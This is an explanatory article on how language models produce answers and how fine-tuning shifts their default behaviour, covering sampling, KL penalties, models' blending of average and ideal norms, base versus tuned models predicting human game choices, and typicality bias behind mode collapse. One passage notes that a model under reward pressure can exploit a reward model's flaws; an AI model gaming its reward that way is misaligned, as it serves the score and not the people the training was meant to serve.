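# What language models treat as typical behaviour, and how fine-tuning changes it

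## How a language model answers, and four meanings of "typical"

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their developers first train the network on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions as an assistant would. Researchers use the term "default behaviour" for what a model does when nothing in its input asks for a particular manner or role. This behaviour is the result of both stages of training.

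A model's default behaviour is what people get without asking for it, so developers put much work into it. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a chosen and often small dataset, can change the default, and so can a long conversation. Any account of such changes has to say what the default was, but the word "typical" can refer to several different things. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a model produces an answer.

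### From scores to an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score (a "logit") for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities add up to one. *Large Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2026), illustrates this step with a four-word vocabulary.

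The textbook's numbers can be used with any sentence. Suppose the text so far asks how many hours of television a person watches in a day, and the only candidates for the next word are "four", "two", "three" and "one". The arithmetic comes from the textbook, but the pairing of these words with scores is invented.

| Next word | Score | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 0.1 | At temperature 10 |
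|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| four | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| two | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| three | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.24 |
| one | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.23 |

The software that runs the model still has to pick a token. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, is to always take the most probable one, so the answer is "four" every time. Jurafsky and Martin point out that text made this way tends to be generic and repetitive. The usual method is sampling, in which the software draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that "four" comes up about 44 times in a hundred and "one" about eight times. A real vocabulary is vastly larger than four words, and its many improbable tokens have enough combined probability that sampling sometimes picks one that spoils a sentence. Developers therefore adjust how the software samples. The most common adjustment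 is temperature, a number by which the software divides every score before applying softmax. A temperature below 1 makes the most probable token even more likely, while a temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. "Temperature zero" is the conventional name for greedy decoding. Two other methods exclude the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

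After choosing a token, the software appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given those before it. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, can therefore miss the most probable answer. Suppose an answer opens with "About" with probability 0.6 and with "Four" with probability 0.4. If two continuations are equally likely after "About", each of those answers has a probability of 0.3. If "hours" is certain to follow "Four", the answer "Four hours" has a probability of 0.4, but greedy decoding misses it by picking "About" first. Different strings can also have the same content, such as "4", "four hours" and "roughly four", so the probability that a model answers four is the sum of the probabilities of all such strings.

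### Base models and tuned models

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the network receives real text and, at each point, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training program compares these with the token that follows in the text. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the right token. In the television example, the error is 0.82 if the document continues with "four" and 2.53 if it continues with "one". The program then adjusts the network's weights, the stored numbers that determine its computations, to reduce the average error.

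This procedure does not check statements against the world. If a model gives "four" a high probability, it has learned that similar texts tend to continue with "four", whether their writers were citing a survey, repeating a common belief or complaining about their children.

A model with only this kind of training is a base model. It continues text, and it follows an instruction only when doing so is a likely continuation. *Post-training*, a later chapter of the same textbook, gives an example from early work with OpenAI's GPT models, in which a model asked to translate "The small dog" into French wrote, in English, that the small dog had crossed the road. In post-training, the developer trains a base model further to turn it into an assistant. The result is a tuned model, which some papers call an "aligned" or "instruct" model. The boundary between the stages has become less clear. *The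 Post-Training Frontier* (Sharma, 2026) lists a "mid-training" stage between pretraining and the later stages, which uses a smaller volume of text from more targeted domains.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects instructions paired with good responses and trains the model further on them, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. Thousands of examples can be enough, and this stage costs a small fraction of what pretraining does.

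In the next step, people (or, increasingly, other models) compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In one pair, on whether garlic helps with colds, the chosen answer says it can help but may make you stink, and the rejected one says garlic might be among the best natural antibiotics. In the classic version of the method, the developer trains a separate reward model on many such comparisons to predict which answers raters will prefer. Then, during reinforcement learning, the model being tuned generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of the answers that score well.

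A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and a model under enough pressure to score well can end up producing text that exploits its flaws. The usual safeguard is a charge for moving away from the starting point. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a 2026 course on post-training, gives the standard form:

total reward = r − λ × KL(tuned model ‖ reference model)

Here r is the reward model's score, the reference model is usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from the reference model.

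KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution is from another. To compute it, take each outcome, divide its probability under the first distribution by its probability under the second, take the logarithm of that ratio, and average the logarithms, weighting each outcome by its probability under the first distribution. Suppose the reference model answers the television question with "two" half the time and "four" half the time, and the tuned model answers "four" nine times in ten. The divergence of the tuned model from the reference is

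0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37.

The divergence would be zero if tuning had changed nothing. Swapping the two models in the formula gives 0.51, so KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, depends on the order. If the tuned model stopped answering "two", the divergence would rise only to 0.69 in the order that the penalty uses, but would be infinite in the opposite order. The penalty is therefore large when the tuned model gives answers that the reference model would almost never give, and small when it stops giving answers that the reference model does give. This matters because the range of answers often narrows during preference training.

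Some tuned models were trained without this penalty. Lambert reports that it is disappearing from training recipes for models that use tools, and that the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 don't use it. Many recipes for reasoning models also drop it. In that kind of training, a program often checks the answer directly, for instance by verifying a mathematical result, and such a check is much harder to exploit than a reward model.

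### Chat templates, system prompts and activations

A tuned model still only continues text. For it to hold a conversation, the software has to lay the exchange out as a single document, using a format called the chat template. Special tokens mark where the developer's instructions, the user's message and the assistant's reply begin and end. According to the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, post-training starts with the choice of such a format. When a user sends a question, the software places it between the markers for a user's turn, adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and has the model generate what follows. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* explains that even a base model works as a rudimentary assistant if someone arranges its input as a dialogue, because the model then completes the lines of a character called the Assistant.

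The system prompt is a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and sets the model's role or rules. Chatbot users normally do not see it. Jurafsky and Martin give a minimal example, two sentences that describe a helpful and knowledgeable assistant and call for concise, correct answers. They also cite the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which is 1,700 words long and includes details as minor as the length of bullet points. Two products can therefore use the same model and behave quite differently. Someone who types a question into a commercial chatbot is probably not seeing how the model behaves without instructions, because the company has already supplied some. Researchers who want to see the default behaviour run the model themselves with an empty or neutral system prompt.

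A prompt changes a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, but not its weights, which are the same for every user and every question. The activations differ from one token to the next and reflect everything in the input up to that point. Researchers with access to a model's internals can record its activations and compare them across situations, which gives them a second kind of evidence besides the model's output.

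### Four answers to one question

The "typical" answer to the question of how many hours of television a person watches in a day could mean at least four things.

One meaning of "typical" is the most probable answer, which in the table above is "four". This answer depends on the model and the prompt, and it may not be near the middle of the range of answers the model produces. Many samples from that table would average just under three, although "three" is only the third most likely word. Researchers find the most probable answer by reading the token probabilities, if they have access to them, or by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) warns that the spread of answers over repeated trials depends on the sampling method as well as the model, so changing the sampling settings can make a model look more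 or less consistent. The paper proposes using top-p sampling with p set to 1, which excludes no tokens and draws each one with the probability the model gives it.

Another possible meaning is the descriptive norm, or how people behave on average. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) reports that people aged 15 and over in the United States watched television for an average of 2.6 hours a day in 2025. Interviewers asked people by telephone what they had done the day before. The average includes people who watched nothing, and it counts television only when it was a person's main activity, so a programme running in the background while someone cooks dinner doesn't count. Other definitions would give different averages. Researchers obtain a model's estimate of the descriptive norm by asking it for the average, and this estimate may not match the survey.

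The prescriptive norm is how people think one ought to behave. Suppose most people think two hours of viewing is the right amount. Diaries of actual viewing could not show whether that amount is right, and a paediatrician and a broadcaster might well disagree about it. In *Normality*, a psychological study of how people judge what is normal, Bear and Knobe ask about the two norms separately. They ask some people to guess the average number of hours, others to name the ideal number, and a third group to say what a normal amount is, without telling them which norm "normal" refers to. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) apply this method to language models. They ask for the average and the ideal in independent conversations, and use a further prompt to ask for the first number that comes to mind.

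Finally, "typical" can describe the conduct of the default persona. A persona is a character, with traits and a manner, that a model can play. The default persona is the one a tuned model plays without instructions, and several papers call it the Assistant. Its typical conduct is a way of responding, which can't be reduced to a single number. To the television question, it might reply that the figure varies with age and country, offer a range of two to four hours, and add a tip for cutting down. With a system prompt that casts it as a bored teenager, the same model might write only "like, six?" Researchers can measure the default persona by having people or another model rate the text for its traits, or by examining activations inside the network, as *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) does. That paper collects answers to a fixed list of questions, once with no system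 prompt and several times with neutral ones such as "Respond as yourself", and averages the activations over the tokens of the answers.

So the same question can yield "four", 2.6, two, and a courteous paragraph with a range in it. Researchers measure each of these differently, so a result about one does not necessarily apply to another. Lowering the temperature makes "four" more frequent but doesn't change the model's estimate of the average. Fine-tuning could make the default persona curt without changing its answer about how much television is good for people. Even two measurements that seem to concern the same distribution can give different results. The title of a 2026 paper, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, describes one such mismatch. A tuned model may correctly state how answers divide across a population, yet fail to reproduce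 that division when asked the question a thousand times.

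## What people do and what people should do: two norms in a model's idea of normal

When people say how much television is normal, they draw on both how much they think people watch and how much they think people should watch. Bear and Knobe's survey respondents put the average at about four hours a day, the ideal at about two and a half, and the normal amount in between. In the Gulf News article *Caught in the normalisation trap*, Bear and Knobe describe the normal as "a blend of statistical and moral notions". Researchers have since found the same pattern in other areas, including what people consider legally reasonable.

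*What Comes to Mind?* (Bear, Knobe and three colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to the numbers people think of first. Sivaprasad and colleagues reprint its results for forty topics, from hours of sleep to parking tickets. In 29 of the forty, the first number that came to mind was on the same side of the estimated average as the ideal. For television, the estimated average was 3.38 hours, the ideal 1.63 and the first number 2.87. There were clear exceptions. People estimated that a fraternity member has about 11 drinks in a weekend and considered fewer than seven ideal, but the first number that came to mind was nearly 16. The usual explanation for the overall tendency is that nobody can consider every possible action, so it helps to think first of options that are both common and good.

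It is less obvious why a language model would show the same tendency. A base model can learn ideals only from what people wrote about them, while a tuned model can also learn them from raters' preferences.

### Three questions and a formula

In their 2024 paper, Sivaprasad and colleagues put the questions about the average, the ideal and the first number that comes to mind to OpenAI's GPT-4. They asked each one ten times per subject at a temperature of 0.8 and averaged the replies. They call the reply to the last question the "sample", and the prompt for it told the model to be spontaneous because there was no correct answer. The paper then measures how far the sample has moved from the average towards the ideal:

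shift = (average − sample) ÷ (average − ideal)

A shift of 0 means the sample equals the average, and a shift of 1 means it equals the ideal. A shift above 1 means the sample has overshot the ideal, and a negative shift means it lies on the opposite side of the average from the ideal. Dividing by the distance between average and ideal allows shifts in hours to be compared with shifts in calories.

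In the paper's example, GPT-4 at temperature zero gave an average of 3.5 hours of television, an ideal of 2 and a sample of 2.5. The sample is 1 hour below the average and the ideal is 1.5 hours below it, so the shift is 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67. The table lists this case with others from the same paper.

| Case | Average | Ideal | Sample | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, television, temperature zero (main text) | 3.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
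| GPT-4, television, temperature zero (appendix) | 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4, television, temperature 0.8 | 3.36 | 1.85 | 3.25 | 0.07 |
| People, television | 3.38 | 1.63 | 2.87 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4, loads of laundry a week, temperature 0.8 | 2.06 | 3.15 | 4.1 | 1.87 |
| GPT-4, calories a day, temperature 0.8 | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.7 | 5.99 |

The first two rows should be identical because they describe the same question at the same temperature, but the main text and the appendix give different samples. The example therefore illustrates the formula, but it is poor evidence that GPT-4's answers about television lean towards the ideal.

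GPT-4 gave consistent answers on 36 of the 40 subjects, and in 24 of those the sample lay on the ideal side of the average. If each sample were equally likely to fall on either side, 24 or more would fall on the ideal side 3.3% of the time. This is the p-value in the paper, from a one-sided test. A two-sided test, which also allows for a pull away from the ideal, would give 6.5%.

### The trouble with three

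The last row of the table shows a bigger problem. GPT-4 put the average daily intake at 2,400 calories and the ideal at 2,000, then gave 3.7 as the first number that came to mind. Because 3.7 is below 2,400, it counts as a move towards the ideal. The same thing happened with the dollars a person cheats on their taxes (2.88), the number of times they check their phone in a day (3.6) and the percentage of students who cheat in an exam (3.35). Of the 36 samples, 25 lie between 2 and 4. At temperature zero, all 40 do, and 30 are exactly 3.

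Most of the averages are well above 3 and most of the ideals are below the averages, so a small number will usually fall on the same side of the average as the ideal, whatever the reason for it. A program that answered "3" to every question would have done so in 26 of the 36 subjects, two more than GPT-4, so GPT-4's count of 24 is no evidence of a pull towards the ideal. The small answers also make the paper's comparison with people hard to interpret. The paper finds no correlation between GPT-4's shifts and people's (−0.02), but people gave answers on the right scale, such as 1,859 calories and 350 dollars.

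The most likely cause is the prompt, since asking for the first number that comes to mind may produce a favourite number, largely regardless of the subject. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports such favourites in GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls, and when the prompt ruled out 42, it answered 37 about half the time. When asked for a number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of calls.

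### An invented hobby

Another experiment in the 2024 paper avoids this problem. Sivaprasad and colleagues made up a hobby called glubbing, so GPT-4 could not have learned anything about it in training. Their prompt listed the weekly glubbing hours of a hundred people, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 10, with a grade from A+ to D− beside each number. In one version, doctors recommended glubbing and more hours earned better grades. In another, doctors warned against it and fewer hours did. A neutral version gave the best grades to hours near the middle.

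GPT-4 reported an average close to the true one in every version. Its samples, over a hundred runs of each version, averaged 46.7 hours when glubbing was healthy and 36.5 when it was harmful. In the neutral version, the sample and the average did not differ significantly, and the shift disappeared when the researchers assigned the grades at random. A preference for a particular number could not explain this result, because the samples changed with the grades.

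However, a model might take a prompt full of medical advice as a request for a sensible number of hours. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the research, partly answers this objection. Its appendix compares ten wordings of the request, some of which tell the model to make sure its number follows the distribution. The samples averaged between 39 and 44 hours when glubbing was harmful, and between 46 and 48 when it was healthy. Warning the model not to go higher, or lower, than the likely values didn't remove the shift. In the healthy version, though, the effect is only about two hours, in a population whose hours typically vary by ten. Ten other made-up words gave similar results.

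The results for other models are more mixed. Meta's Llama 3 70B behaved much like GPT-4. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B moved up to 54 hours when glubbing was healthy, but it also moved up slightly when glubbing was harmful, from an average of 45.2 to a sample of 46.9. The appendix marks this second increase as significant, although a decrease was expected.

### What the published version repairs

The published study extends the questions about real subjects from 40 to 500, in areas such as health, schooling, politics and travel. According to its project page, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), samples drifted towards the ideal across 15 models, and the drift was stronger in larger models and after instruction tuning. The glubbing results do not fit the claim about size very well. Mistral 7B, one of the smallest models in that comparison, moved by nine hours when glubbing was healthy, while GPT-4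 moved by less than two hours.

The new version only partly fixes the weakness of the old one. The main prompt for glubbing now asks for a sample number to represent the hours, which is less likely to make the model default to one number. But the appendix lists the 500 subjects without giving the average, ideal and sample for each, so a reader can't check whether the samples cluster around one number again. It also reprints the temperature-zero table, in which every sample lies between 2 and 4, and presents it as further support.

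A medical case study in the same appendix is more convincing because it does include the values. GPT-4 estimated recovery times for 34 lists of symptoms (one of which appears twice). The sample was on the ideal side of the average in 25 cases, equal to the average in six and on the other side in three. The samples range from 2 to 12.1, so they vary with the illness. For fever, chills, shortness of breath and skin sores, the average was 4.1, the ideal 2.5 and the sample 2.7. A hospital that used such samples to plan its beds would tend to underestimate recovery times.

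### Typical examples of a kind

Both versions of the research also borrow a task from Bear and Knobe about categories. GPT-4 rated six short descriptions in each of eight categories, such as dogs, salads and high-school teachers. It rated how average and how ideal each one was, and then how good, how "paradigmatic" and how "prototypical" an example of its category it was. The last three ratings were combined into a prototype score. One description is of a 25-year-old teacher who captivates students and gets them into good colleges. GPT-4 rated this teacher 1 out of 7 for being average and 7 for being ideal, and the prototype score was 6.7.

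In 39 of the 46 descriptions where the average and ideal ratings differed, the prototype score lay on the ideal side of the average rating. The effect is weaker but still present with the "prototypical" rating alone, which doesn't imply praise as "good example" does. On that rating, 31 descriptions are on the ideal side, 13 show no shift and two shift the other way.

The effect is harder to interpret, because it could reflect how people use words like "normal" and "prototypical". People judge prototypes in a similar way, and GPT-4's shifts correlate with people's at 0.33 on this task. A model that had learned this usage exactly would also blend the two norms, even if it had no bias of its own towards the ideal.

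GPT-4's stated ideals differ from people's. It gave an ideal of zero for 19 of the real subjects, including the share of high-school students who drink under age, for which people's answers averaged 13.7%. People's average ideal was zero for only one subject, cheating on a partner. Part of this gap comes from averaging, since an average over many people is zero only if everyone answers zero, whereas GPT-4 tends to repeat the same ideal on every run.

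The project page lists the pretraining text and post-training as possible sources of the ideals but does not settle the question. To separate their effects, researchers have to compare a base model with the tuned model made from it.

### Predicting what people did

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, make this comparison with 120 pairs of models from 23 families. They test how well each model predicts 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games, rather than asking the models about averages or ideals.

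There are four kinds of games. In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value with each round. In persuasion, a seller who profits from every sale describes a product in each of twenty rounds, and the buyer decides each time whether to believe the description. In negotiation, the players haggle over a price and can leave for another partner. The fourth kind consists of two classic games, each played ten times, in which each player has two choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

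For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and the history so far, and ended the prompt where the decision would come. They read the model's probabilities for the possible words, such as "accept" and "reject". Since the model generated no text, sampling settings could not affect the result. A model's score is the correlation between its probabilities and what people chose, and the model with the higher score in a pair wins the comparison. The researchers left out pairs in which either model put too little probability on the decision words, or in which neither predicted people's choices even moderately well. That left 235 comparisons for the multi-round games.

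| Setting | Base model ahead | Tuned model ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-choice games | 81 | 13 |
| All multi-round games | 213 | 22 |
| Two-choice games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Prompt format does not explain why the base models won. In the original comparison, which they won by nearly ten to one, base models received plain text while tuned models received their chat template. Shapira and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same format for both. Base models won by 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat template, which the base models had never seen in training. Format may still account for some of the original margin.

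Rewording the prompts made little difference either. Across ten wordings tested on bargaining and negotiation, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. They won 105 to 3 when the prompt told the models to predict what a human would do, and 100 to 6 when it told them to act selfishly. The base models' advantage also grew with model size. In bargaining, the median gap in correlation rose from 0.22 for models with fewer than three billion weights to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

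The last two rows of the table show the opposite result. For games played once, the researchers used 2,416 computer-generated games with about 93,000 human decisions. Tuned models won by 4.1 to 1 and were ahead in all twelve types of game. They also won by 2.2 to 1 on 1,001 choices between two gambles, which involve no opponent.

A similar reversal occurs within the longer games. In the first round of bargaining, before the players have any history, tuned models beat base models in 61 comparisons and lost 32. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4. The same switch occurs in negotiation and persuasion, though the tuned models' first-round leads are smaller. A difference between datasets can't be the cause, because the rounds come from the same games and the same players.

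### Does tuning replace one norm with the other?

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training gives models a normative bias. Raters reward answers that are fair, cooperative and socially appropriate, and tuned models come to predict that people will behave that way. In a long game, however, people bluff, retaliate and hold grudges. The researchers reject the idea that tuning simply damages the models, because damaged models would not predict people's choices better than base models do in lotteries and one-shot games.

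The paper uses "normative" for two different standards. One is what raters approve of, and the other is the Nash equilibrium of a game, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In one-shot games, the predictions of tuned models correlate with the equilibrium at 0.41 and those of base models at 0.28, and the paper counts this as a shift towards norms. But the equilibrium of a single prisoner's dilemma is for both players to betray each other, which a rater would probably not praise as fair and cooperative. A model that moved towards equilibrium in that game would move away from what raters approve of.

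No one in the study rated the human decisions for how fair or appropriate they were, so the claim that tuned models lean towards approved choices is an inference from where they win and lose. The study scores models by correlation, which ignores a constant error, so a tuned model that overestimated the chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points every time would get the same score as one that was exactly right. A uniform lean towards niceness therefore would not make a model lose any comparisons. The tuned models are worse at predicting how people's choices vary from one situation to the next.

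Tuned models may also be better at short, well-defined problems. Textbooks are full of one-shot games and lotteries, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that tuning may reinforce textbook answers. A model that reads a payoff table more accurately will come closer to the equilibrium, and it will predict people better wherever they respond sensibly to payoffs. This would explain the tuned models' wins without involving approval, but not why they fall behind once a game has a history.

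Narrowing might explain that part. Tuned models often put nearly all their probability on one answer, and if a model does this every time, its probabilities can't reflect that one offer is a little more tempting than another. Raters could cause narrowing without favouring ideal conduct, for instance through typicality bias, their tendency to prefer familiar text when quality is equal. Narrowing may not even require raters. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* finds that a tuned version of Mistral 7B reproduces a requested distribution much less well than its base model, although the model's developer publicly described the tuning as supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning from human feedback. The base models in that study were also unreliable, so tuning worsened an existing fault. But narrowing cannot be the whole explanation.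 In the lotteries and one-shot games, the models had to match the proportion of people who chose each option, so overconfidence should have lowered their scores, yet the tuned models did better.

Fine-tuning does not entirely replace the descriptive norm, because tuned models can still report it. GPT-4 gave the correct average for glubbing even though its samples moved towards the better grades. GPT-4o, told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, answered A in all 200 calls, but gave 70 and 30 when asked to describe the distribution. Its descriptions were also more accurate than its samples for real opinions, tested on 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. Asking GPT-4o to play 100 different respondents, one at a time, gave an error of 0.46 on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). Asking it once for the whole distribution gave an error of 0.22.

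Nobody has compared base and tuned models in the multi-round games by asking them to describe what people do. The prompt that told models to predict a human's choice comes close, but the researchers still took the prediction from the probability of a single word. If tuned models could state the percentage of people who would reject a given offer as accurately as base models predict it, tuning would have changed how the models answer but left their information about people intact.

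## How post-training changes the probabilities of answers

If tuning leaves a model's information about people intact, it must change how the model turns that information into an answer. Researchers can look for this change by giving a base model and its tuned version the same text and comparing the probabilities they assign to the next token.

### Comparing models token by token

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used greedy decoding to generate tuned models' answers to 1,000 questions. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the tuned model's answer so far, then recorded the base model's rank for the tuned model's next token. On average, that token was the base model's top-ranked token at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%.

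The tokens that did change were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank", "Remember", the start of a list or the apology that opens a refusal. In one example, the key word of the answer, "Chihuahua", was the first choice of both models. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on. Lin and colleagues took this as support for the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the idea that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining and learns only an assistant's style from tuning. They also got base models to act as assistants without tuning by putting a system prompt and three worked examples before each question.

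The high agreement is partly a result of the method, because the base model was always continuing the tuned model's words. An opening such as "Thank you for asking! The" already makes an answer more likely. Two models that agree at 77.7% of positions could also still write very different texts. If agreement at each position were independent, they would agree on 20 tokens in a row less than 1% of the time. Comparing ranks also misses changes in probability. If tuning raised the probability of "four" from 0.44 to 0.95, "four" would rank first in both models and the comparison would count the position as unchanged. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) found a difference of this kind, with the tuned model putting most of the probability on one or two tokens and the base model spreading it more evenly.

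Later work confirmed that the changes are concentrated in a few places. *Nudging* (2024) found that base and tuned versions of larger models, such as Llama 2 70B and Gemma 2 27B, disagree mainly where the base model is uncertain. There is less support for the claim that tuning teaches only style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that improvements in style level off after about 100 training examples, while reasoning keeps improving with more. Style can also affect accuracy. In an example from *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), opening with "To find" led the model to work through the problem in steps, which makes a correct answer more likely.

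*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning in which a program checks the final answer. The next-token probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 98% of positions in one version and more than 83% in the other. Supervised fine-tuning changed the probabilities at many more positions.

The team then swapped tokens between the models during attempts at problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. In each of the base model's solutions, they replaced an average of 38 tokens, under 4% of the text, with choices from the less altered of the two trained models. Accuracy rose from 8% to 25%, about the trained model's own level. Putting 29 of the base model's choices into each of the trained model's solutions brought accuracy back down to 8%. Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable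 to a human reader. So the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much training has changed a model's abilities.

Even where the probabilities differed substantially, the trained model's first choice was usually among the base model's top three, so training had mostly promoted candidates that were already plausible. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the length of the program needed to get good performance out of a model. Pretraining already makes strong performance possible, and post-training makes the necessary program much shorter.

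### Training on answers alone

If a base model already has most of what an assistant needs, very little training should bring it out. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. They took a standard set of 1,030 instructions with good answers, deleted the instructions, and trained base models on the answers alone. They also trained base models on a single narrow task, such as writing poems from titles. A language model then compared each trained model's responses to a broad range of requests with those of the same base model tuned in the normal way. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good.

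| Change to the base model | Win rate, Llama 2 7B | Win rate, OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Training on answers without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Training on maths word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Training on poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Training on recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Training on short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Training on chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% | not tested |

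Training on answers alone cannot teach a model which answer belongs to which instruction, so the model must have learned that in pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues found that the untuned Llama 2 gave an instruction's own answer a higher probability than an answer to another instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the tuned version. A base model fails as an assistant because it gives all answers a low probability compared with other ways of continuing the text, so training that makes answers in general more likely is enough to make it produce the right one.

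Models trained on one narrow task usually still answer other requests normally. A model trained only on maths problems writes an ordinary biography or recipe when asked, though the answer often ends with four hash signs and a number, as the solutions in its training set do. It follows the full maths format only when the request resembles a maths problem. The exception is a model trained on chess games, which responds to nearly everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is because nearly all chess games open with one of a few moves.

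The hand-written rules involve no training. They multiply the base model's token probabilities by fixed factors. One rule makes the end of the answer more likely as it gets longer, another makes tokens that have already appeared less likely, and the third adjusts the probabilities of 15 words, such as "I" and "We", with which base models tended to begin mistaken refusals. Removing any one of the rules lowered the win rate to between 10% and 16%. Even with all three, the result is a weak assistant, and the paper rates only one of its three sample answers as really good. But the rules show that simple changes can get a base model surprisingly far in following instructions. The token counts alone could not show this. A poor chess program, for example, may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves without there being any simple way to tell which of the other 5% to change.

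Pretraining data might have included instructions and answers, which would make these results less surprising. Llama 2's developer has not ruled this out. OLMo's results are similar, though its developers did not deliberately include such data in pretraining.

### Why familiar answers win

One tuned model, asked several times for a story beginning "Without a goodbye,", kept writing about a woman called Elara who vanishes, leaving her side of the bed cold. Researchers call this mode collapse, the loss of variety when a tuned model keeps giving its few most probable answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute part of it to typicality bias, a preference for familiar text among the people who compare answers for preference training. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, and to judge it more likely to be true.

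The argument can be written in a few lines. Let p(y) be the probability that the base model gives to an answer y, and let q(y) be the answer's true quality. A reward model trained on biased ratings gives the score

r(y) = q(y) + α × ln p(y)

where α is the strength of the bias. The logarithm of p(y) stands for how typical the answer is, because a base model gives high probability to the kind of text it has seen often.

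Training then looks for the distribution π that maximises the penalised reward described earlier, here with β in place of λ and the base model as the reference:

average of r(y) under π − β × KL(π ‖ p)

To find the best π, define another distribution

p\*(y) = p(y) × e^(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r(y) gives r(y) = β ln(p\*(y)/p(y)) + β ln Z. With that in place of r(y), the quantity to maximise becomes

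β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ p\*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best π is p\*.

The last step is to put the biased score into p\*. Since e^(α ln p(y)/β) is the same as p(y) raised to the power α/β, the result is

π(y) ∝ p(y)^γ × e^(q(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Here ∝ means "proportional to". The last factor is the same for all answers of equal quality, so their relative probabilities depend only on their base probabilities, raised to a power above 1.

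Suppose three equally good answers have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the power is 3, which means that α is twice β. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each cube by their sum, 0.160, gives new probabilities of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The most likely answer was 2.5 times as likely as the least likely one and is now almost 16 times as likely. At a power of 10, the most likely answer would come up 99% of the time. Without the bias, α would be zero and the power would be 1, so the probabilities would not change.

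### How strong the bias is

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using base probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, each with an error of 0.07.

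However, equally correct answers can differ in quality. A base model may assign a low probability to a clumsy or disorganised answer, and readers may also find that answer less helpful, so part of the estimated bias may be a reasonable preference for clear writing.

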